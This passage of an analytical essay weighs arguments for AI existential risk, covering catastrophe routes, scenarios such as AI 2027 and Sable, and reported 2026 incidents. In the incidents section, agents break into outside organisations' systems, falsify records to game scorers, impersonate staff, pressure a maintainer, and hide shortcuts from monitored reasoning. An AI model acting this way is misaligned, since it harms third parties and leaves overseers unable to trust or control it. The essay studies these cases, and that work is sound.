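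The step from dependence on AI to a permanent loss of control is harder to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the process into three parts: people hand important decisions to AI, they become less able to steer events, and they lose any realistic way to regain that ability. Handing over decisions isn't enough, because people might keep the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another slow route, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kulveit's version needs no such event, so people might never notice when they lost control.

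Someone who rejects instrumental convergence can still accept any of these routes, but the routes aren't independent. All of them assume that AI becomes much more capable and that people use it widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows what shared steps do in a simpler case with two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that AI transforms the economy, $p_2$ that it then takes over, $p_3$ that it is misaligned, and $p_4$ that it resists correction even though it is aligned. If the first two are 50% and the last two are 40%, the misaligned route has a probability of 10%, and the aligned route adds 6 percentage points, for a total of 16%. Further routes through the same takeover could not raise the total above 25%, because they all require the first two steps, and $p_1p_2$ is 25%.

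Covering several routes to catastrophe also makes it harder to recommend a response. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted groups may help with some dangers, while concentrated power is a reason to spread access more widely. A speaker who mentions only misuse can ask for tighter control in a sentence, but one who also mentions the seizure of power has to explain who would hold that control and what would stop them from abusing it.

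A speaker with little time can present just one route to catastrophe. If its premises are sound, the argument remains valid without the other routes, and that route's probability is a minimum for the whole risk. But leaving out one of the route's premises only hides a condition that still has to be true.

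## Why a detailed path to catastrophe is hard to give

Listeners who hear a single route to catastrophe often ask exactly how AI would kill everyone. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe this in convincing detail. He understood the frustration, but he thinks people should be glad of the vagueness. He gives three reasons why a convincing path is hard to supply, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

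1. The most convincing argument would be a working recipe for extinction, and publishing it would create the danger.
2. A convincing warning changes what people do, so the catastrophe it predicts may never happen.
3. Any path that people can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence.

### Testing the paradoxes on bombs and germs

Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb that readers could check would persuade almost anyone, whereas speculation that a future AI might discover such instructions persuades far fewer people. But filling in even one step, such as by showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than physicists thought, would make such a bomb easier to build.

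The case for fearing nuclear war mostly avoids this problem. Governments already have the weapons, so explaining how a false alarm could lead to a launch doesn't teach anyone to build one. The problem does arise with nuclear terrorism. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes how the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that he knew of a bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". At least two people read the published remark and worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the uranium or plutonium is hard to get.

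Pathogens have no ingredient that scarce, so the details matter more, as the dispute over bird flu showed. In January 2026, Nielsen gave a talk that covered specific viruses. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the published text of the talk, omits that section. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He complains that critics can call such a discussion vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. Stories about AI takeover often use an engineered virus as the weapon, so the people who write them face the same choice.

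The paradox about warnings applies to all three dangers. If someone around 1940 had convincingly shown that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would probably not have built them. Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria have given up their own work on them, and if everyone else does the same, no outbreak will prove them right. This harms the reputation of the people who give warnings more than it harms their arguments. Most warnings are about what will happen if people carry on as before, so changing course doesn't refute them. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

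A warning can also hasten what it warns about. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany might be working on them. The letter helped start the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Only the paradox about superhuman intelligence is specific to AI. Ordinary people with known weapons could start a nuclear war, and biologists could explain how they would engineer a virus. But novelists struggle to write characters much cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described superintelligence as "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall isn't completely opaque, since no machine will break the laws of physics.

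This paradox is also less serious than it sounds. If a large group of skilled people could carry out a plan, a superintelligence probably could too, and perhaps much faster. A path that humans can describe therefore gives a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. But it also gives critics something specific to attack, and nobody can check the reply that a real superintelligence would think of something better.

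Nielsen points out that the paradoxes hamper both sides, whether or not the danger is real. The lack of a concrete scenario would be a good reason to doubt a warning about a meteor strike or a natural pandemic. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a warning about AI, because people who knew of a recipe for catastrophe would keep it secret. Sceptics can't prove that AI is safe by blocking every path on a list, because the list may be incomplete. But the lack of a published recipe doesn't support the worried side either, since nobody would publish one if none existed.

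### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen discusses the danger without describing a path to it. He asks people to set AI aside and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare build a device that destroys the world. He calls this a recipe for ruin. Whether one exists depends on physics and on what people can already make, so the objection that AI won't have godlike powers doesn't settle the question. If a recipe seems possible, the next question is whether a superintelligence could find it.

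Nielsen's fictional example is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches, so one crystal in the sea would freeze all the oceans. Some people argue that it can't exist because so many water molecules have been moving about for so long that it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen answers that this only makes it unlikely to form by accident. Even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules would almost never form by chance, but someone might still make it on purpose.

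Something slightly like ice-nine happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria evolved a new way of using sunlight that released oxygen. The oxygen very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. Fire is a milder example of a small cause with a huge effect. One person can start a fire at no cost, but the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

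For a recipe for ruin to cause a catastrophe, it has to exist, an AI has to find it, the AI's safeguards have to fail, and somebody has to use it. Nielsen's 2025 follow-up gives evidence for the last two. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. And some people do want to end the world. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to start an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill millions. Although the cult had money, trained scientists and murderous intent, its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give such a group the competence the cult lacked.

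In the follow-up, Nielsen mainly argues that the basic danger is the power AI gives, whether people or machines use it. He thinks that many people reject the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. His version, like the misuse route, can leave out the AI's goals, but it needs the untestable premise that the world contains recipes for ruin. This premise is a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen discussed it at length with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thought it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes with its technology and institutions.

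Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will deal with smaller problems as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He accepts that this usually works, but he doubts whether institutions could keep up if AI made discovery much faster. That doubt depends on a forecast about AI that a sceptic may not share.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Another answer to "how exactly?" is that nobody needs to know. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky has used this comparison since at least 2008, with Garry Kasparov as the grandmaster. Anyone who could always predict Kasparov's next move would play at least as well as Kasparov. So if AI becomes much cleverer than people, we should expect to be unable to say how it would win.

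The chess reply is short, and nearly everyone accepts it about chess. How well it carries over depends on how large the AI's advantage is. Chess players measure this with ratings. If a player's rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The best programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best humans, though the comparison is loose because the two groups mostly play separately. No such rating exists for a conflict between AI and humanity, so the chess reply depends on an assumption that the gap would be large.

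The reply also assumes that the world is like chess. In some games, extra skill stops helping. A superintelligence could only draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses, which is why Nielsen leaves that game out of his definition of superintelligence. In chess, the players have equal forces, both see the whole board, and there is no luck. In a real conflict, people would start with nearly all the weapons and factories, and the AI would have to guess how they would react. But the AI could also do things no chess player can, such as copy itself or persuade some of its opponents to change sides.

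The chess reply therefore works best on listeners who already expect AI to become far better than people at almost everything. Someone who doubts that the gap will be so large needs a separate argument for it.

### Why detail persuades

A speaker who does describe a path has the opposite problem, because the story may convince people more than it should. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

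$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how often people break this rule, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. In one version of the test, 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

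They also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. An invasion is only one way relations could break down, so the second probability can't be higher. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

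No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. People asked only about diplomatic relations may have guessed too low because they failed to imagine why relations would break down. A scenario can therefore give someone a good reason to raise their estimate, if it describes a path they had overlooked. But they shouldn't find the scenario more likely than the general outcome it leads to. A reader who believes that AI will release a plague in 2030 should be even more confident that AI will cause some catastrophe at some time.

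### AI 2027

The most widely discussed detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project. The team found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they wrote out their best guess with numbers, going month by month for much of 2027. They called this an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go, but hoped that a complete story would reveal connections they had missed and that definite predictions would let people check later who had been right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

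In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 its system Agent-4 is better at this research than any human, and 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and takeover. But each clue could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

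AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the leading AI company slows down and one in which it keeps racing. In the racing ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

The part about Agent-4 adds most to the argument, because it explains why people might not switch off a machine they distrusted. They might have only ambiguous evidence and a competitor close behind. A reader can find this believable without accepting anything about chemical sprays. But the detail could also do harm. *AI 2027* notes that ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in the behaviour of real AI systems, which learn from human writing. If so, a popular story about AI takeover could influence later systems, which is a weaker version of the danger in publishing a recipe.

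Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the ending of the AI 2027 scenario in an essay that Kokotajlo (2025) reposted, with comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He estimated that better air filtering could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and simple improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18, which he thought enough to stop even measles. He accepted that a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but an AI that expected its attack to fail even in part might not try it.

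Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he said was less realistic because the authors had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. But he didn't think the messiness would save humanity. He argued that if the company and the government both trusted a misaligned superintelligence, it would have a stronger position than its opponents as well as more skill. This argument is stronger than the chess reply because it doesn't depend on skill alone, but it needs the extra premise that people would have given the AI that position.

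The researcher Abram Demski made the chess reply, commenting that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any we can think of. He added that the defences would come from AI systems allied with the attacker, and those systems could leave out the defences that mattered. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, answered that an AI that failed to produce obvious defences might give itself away. Kokotajlo doubted that people could tell sabotage from an ordinary difference in priorities. By then they were arguing about whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the attacker, and the virus hardly mattered. Refuting the bioweapon scenario had not changed the authors' conclusion, so their conclusion did not depend on it.

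The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objected to the whole method. He called the scenario a work of fiction and compared its effect to that of the Linda problem. He supposed that it needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and calculated

$$0.05^8 \approx 4 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about four in a hundred billion. This is a good reason not to expect events to follow the story exactly, but as an estimate of the danger it is an example of Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy, since better AI researchers would make several of the other developments more likely. Marcus also wrote that if one development came late, the whole timeline would move back. In that case the date would be wrong, but the ending could still come true.

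In *AI 2027*, AI agents are helping greatly with AI research by the end of 2025. Marcus thought it far more likely that such agents would remain demonstrations for years. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made their coding about four times as fast, and Kokotajlo, allowing for exaggeration, put the figure at about two. *The AI 2027 Scenario*, a January 2026 blog post, seems closer to the truth. It judges the complete story unlikely but each of its basic elements plausible. It also asks whether adding 20 years to the timeline would make anyone feel much better.

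Marcus also feared that the scenario would speed up the race it warned against, by helping AI companies raise money and encouraging hawks in the United States and China. If he is right, a vivid warning can speed up a race, as Einstein's letter did.

The authors have since revised the dates in *AI 2027* more than the story. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo had already said that he should have taken a colleague's advice and called it "AI 2028". The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changed the story too, giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because the real race looked closer than the one in *AI 2027*.

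In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They thought the chapter on automated coding in early 2026 had been very accurate, but they counted the next one, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss because China had apparently not merged its AI projects. They were assessing their own work, but a vaguer warning could not have been checked this way at all. Their success so far is evidence about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about the takeover, which comes later in the scenario.

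### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no dates. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable does most of its thinking in a form people can't read, and plans to escape. It copies itself to other computers, makes money and gets people to work for it, some without knowing what they are working for. Later it releases a virus that causes cancer. The survivors need cures and replacements for lost workers, so they give AI systems more and more to do, until Sable no longer needs people.

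The story shows how software without a body could act in the world, which the chess reply leaves out. Sable starts with no army or factories and gets what it needs by paying, tricking and helping people. The story also shows why an AI might keep people alive for a while, since it would need them to run the power stations until machines could.

Like Kraus, Scott Alexander thought the story made things too easy for Sable. Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, complained in a review that the plot relied on a new technique that suddenly made the AI far more capable. A reader who expects gradual progress can reject the story at that point, before Sable has done anything.

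Yudkowsky and Soares defend the story by saying that they don't expect events to happen this way. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. But people have watched ice melt countless times, and physics explains why almost any arrangement of the molecules ends the same way, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to support their prediction with the rest of the book, where they argue that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals and that people couldn't stop it. A sceptic who finds a flaw in Sable's plan still has to answer those claims, for example by showing that training can reliably give AI systems the goals their makers intend.

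## What evidence is missing and what has lately been supplied

Yudkowsky and Soares had to invent an AI, Sable, for their 2025 book because they had no real case of an AI system leaving a test and attacking strangers' computers. A year later, anyone making their argument could cite several.

A real case shortens an argument by replacing the reasoning needed to predict it. In 2022, someone who thought an AI system might break into a company's computers had to explain that developers reward what they can measure, that a capable system may score well in ways nobody intended, that using other people's machines can help it do so, and that a rule against using them might not stop it. The listener could object at each step. Once a system has broken in, the speaker can simply report it, and the listener can accept that it happens without understanding why.

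A single case can prove only a premise about what *some* systems do. For example, one break-in by an AI system proves that some AI systems break into computers. Carlsmith's premise 4 has this form, though it also requires a trillion dollars of damage. No single incident can establish his premise 3, which compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build.

A case can also settle a premise without making the conclusion much more likely. If $H$ is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and $E$ is the new evidence, then

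$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a listener starts with a p(doom) of 10% and thinks an AI break-in by 2026 was 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't, since even a manageable technology has accidents. The ratio of those two likelihoods is 1.5, so the break-in raises the listener's p(doom) only to about 14%. The speaker no longer has to argue that AI would ever do such a thing, but still has to make the rest of the argument.

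### No agreed base rate

People who distrust a long argument often ask how frequently similar things have happened. Nobody has seen a species build something more capable than itself, so they have to choose a broader class of past events, and the answer depends on which class they choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at

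$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. That figure is crude, because some years were far more dangerous than others, but people who dispute it can at least agree on what to count. For species that have built a more capable successor, $n$ is zero and the rule gives 50%, which is only the assumption it started from. If the trials are new technologies instead, and 100 important ones have arrived without ending humanity, the rule gives about 1%. (Even that record is biased, since nobody would be alive to write down an exception.)

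People worried about AI often prefer to compare it with a new species. They argue that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human dominance better than intelligence does. People also control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

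Each comparison leaves out something that one side considers essential. Comparing AI to earlier technologies ignores its ability to make plans, and comparing it to earlier species ignores that people design it. A speaker who uses either comparison has to defend it, which makes the argument longer again.

### The record in 2022

The best baseline is a slightly later paper, Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). It examines the case premise by premise, and most of the experiments it covers date from 2022 or before. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, as the boat-racing program did. The evidence that they learn wrong goals from well-specified training was weak, because all the examples came from demonstrations and researchers couldn't tell what goal, if any, a system had learned. Mathematical proofs showed that seeking power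 is the best strategy for most goals in certain simplified settings, but Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power in the real world.

Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Several said that experimental evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern. One said that intelligent critics had made a good objection, which was that anyone who accepted arguments of this kind would also have to believe "lots of other people saying crazy sounding things". The researcher agreed that this sort of evidence is weaker and easier to fake.

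| Premise | Public evidence in 2022 | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can outdo the best humans | Board games, arithmetic, some image recognition | Proofs of famous open problems |
| People will have it act as an agent | Mostly games and simulations | Agents that work alone for hours, thousands at a time |
| It will exceed its authority | Simulations, and chatbots' answers about wanting power | Break-ins at outside organisations during tests |
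| People may not notice in time | Mostly thought experiments | Release tests that gave no warning, and written reasoning that left out shortcuts |
| Humans will lose control for good | None | None |

### Superhuman ability

The evidence for the first premise has improved most. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In October an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of computer science. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the model had no human input. In November AI helped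 prove the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after Kraus discussed such a feat as part of the Sable story.

These results show that machines can do more than repeat what people already knew. They are less conclusive about Carlsmith's premise 1, which concerns abilities that bring power. His list of such abilities includes scientific research, but mathematics is an unusual part of that research because a computer can check a proof. It is harder to train machines in political strategy or persuasion because no such check exists.

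Other evidence from the same autumn is less impressive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. When outside investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the break-in at Hugging Face, the model made errors that they thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided.

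The proofs also shorten the argument less for the public than for mathematicians. Most people know what happened to Hiroshima but have never heard of Navier–Stokes, so anyone making the argument has to explain the problem and why it was hard to solve.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2022 Grace was unsure how goal-directed the machines would be. AI companies now run many agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of them for one set of tests, in which each agent had to break into a practice target by exploiting one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, which they had not intended.

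For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying AI agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its servers. These agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway.

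The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer might look at how they had got them, though OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The break-in partly supports instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks sought the same access and the same shared tools without being told to. But they all had the same final aim, a passing score, so their behavior is weak evidence about agents whose goals differ widely. They also didn't put their own survival first. Some agreed to crash or end their own runs to gather information for the others.

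The agents did falsify entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious trials. They were trying to fool the scorer, and Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions for the investigation to answer. The questions didn't include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after that period. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. Most of the others were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The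 investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. At first it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. In September, after a fuller study and a fourth case, Anthropic decided that it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote.

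The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the incident, each time making it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

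The other models were less worrying. An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real, though the reruns suggest this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When the researchers added clues that it was not authorised, the model attacked significantly less often. In all four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

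Both companies' first explanations proved unreliable within weeks, so anyone who cites these incidents has to explain what they are evidence of. A sceptic can accept all the facts and still consider the incidents accidents.

The companies had told the models to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards, which may weaken this evidence. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the problem isn't limited to one company or one faulty set-up. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

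In November the Chinese technology site IT之家 described a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its safeguards on (*谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控*, 2026). It reported that the safety company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The agents targeted the real systems of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and some pretended to be its employees. When the researchers switched the test to a copy of the institute's website, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. This is better evidence of AI deceiving people than the Hugging Face case, but the order never to give up may have made the agents unusually persistent.

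The clearest example from outside a test is smaller. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. Anthropic (2026) calls the incident a "real-world warning sign" in an account of its own simulations.

### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcuts

METR and Anthropic learned about the models' motives largely from the reasoning the models wrote while deciding what to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little to disguise their reasoning, even while tampering with other records. If models stopped writing down their intentions, an investigation like METR's would be much harder.

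Google has shown one way this could happen. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of actual shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as before.

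The penalty probably made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. In 2022, claiming that training could teach a system to look honest without being honest meant asking listeners to imagine it. The run in which the model stopped is a measured example of something close to that. It doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything, since training may just have made certain words less likely. The run was also small and wasn't part of training any production model.

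Google's results for the finished Gemini 4 Argon are more reassuring. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such tests give a model a realistic chance to do something that only a misaligned system would do, such as disabling the program that monitors it. A model that does not take that chance may be well aligned, or it may have detected that it was being tested.

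### What nobody has observed

No AI system is known to have taken power from people and kept it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access within days. Nobody has shown that any of the systems in the 2026 incidents had long-term plans of its own, and the damage was tiny compared with the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's argument.

The estimates of Carlsmith's premises show how much depends on the missing part. If the new evidence made premises 1 to 4 certain, which it doesn't, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5% to 38%. The superforecasters' total would rise from 0.2% to only 2%, because they gave premise 5 a probability of 5%. Anyone who agrees with the superforecasters could accept every incident of 2026 as proof that AI agents misbehave and still expect people to stop the agents.

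The incidents give such a person some support, because people recovered after each one, though each also shows that AI agents will exceed their authority. Anthropic's newer models also did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Worried people can reply that 30% is still high, and that Anthropic's checks before release hadn't warned it about behaviour this serious. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

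Some of the evidence about a lasting loss of control could arrive before the event. If an AI system ran outside its owners' control for months, paid for its own computers and defeated several attempts to remove it, that would prove that people can lose control for a while, and a speaker could drop most of the argument for premise 5. None of the 2026 cases went that far. Proof that the loss was permanent would come too late to serve as a warning, because people who had lost control for ten years might still regain it in the eleventh.

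Experiments have a similar limit. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the harm was real. Researchers can make tests more convincing, but the most convincing test of whether an AI system would seize power would give it a real chance to do so.

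### Before and after August 1945

The case for the atomic bomb also moved from derivation to observation. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, argued in a secret memorandum that a bomb was possible. Their readers had to accept that a factory could separate a rare form of uranium, that fast neutrons would split it, and that a kilogram or so would be enough. Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was possible, but it needed tens of kilograms. Some officials remained unconvinced for years. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, claimed expertise in explosives and told Harry Truman that the bomb would never go off.

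The first nuclear test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, proved to the few people who knew about it that an atomic bomb could work. Everyone else learned this three weeks later, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

A demonstration can provide evidence before a disaster. In June 1945, Chicago scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The US government did not do so. The AI incidents resemble the New Mexico test more than Hiroshima, since specialists studied them closely and they did little harm to the public.

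Much of the case about nuclear war also still rested on argument after Hiroshima. In August 1945 only one country had the bomb, and nobody knew how soon others would get it or whether they would build thousands. The Soviet Union's first test, in 1949, showed how soon a second country would get it. Evidence for the other premises took decades to arrive, and people can still only reason about a full nuclear war.

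A working bomb was good evidence about later bombs because the physics stayed the same. AI developers, however, retrain their systems every few months. The next model may be safer, as Anthropic's later models were in its simulation, or it may be more dangerous because it is more capable. Anyone who uses the Mythos 5 incident as evidence about the systems of 2030 therefore has to explain why training will not have fixed the problem by then, which requires repeating much of Carlsmith's long discussion of alignment.

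## Attempts to write a short version

Yudkowsky and Soares needed a book to explain the danger to newcomers, but others have tried to do it in far fewer words. Linch Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) sets out the simplest argument he knew of. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post, leaves out the parables and philosophical asides common in Yudkowsky's writing. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, by the blogger Reardon, starts from a single conditional sentence. If the case is long because people have explained it badly, these writers should have been able to shorten it without losing any of the argument.

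In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares called the book concise at about 60,000 words. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, reduces the book's explicit premises to three sentences.

| Text | Words in the outline | Words in the whole text | A premise the outline leaves out | An early objection from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch | 74 | about 2,500 | AI systems with different goals would get their way | Misuse of AI makes a simpler case |
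| *The Basic Case For Doom* | 53 | about 1,500 | Most goals give an AI a reason to stop people interfering | Superintelligence may not come soon, and the post doesn't define it |
| *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* | 19 | about 1,050 | More intelligence would help attackers at least as much as defenders | None (the one comment on the post agreed) |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 38 | about 60,000 | A superintelligence would have long-term goals | People might just build a better chatbot |

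The outline makes up between 2% and 4% of each of the three posts. The rest explains and supports the premises and answers objections, so a much shorter version has to leave some of that out.

### Linch's diagnosis

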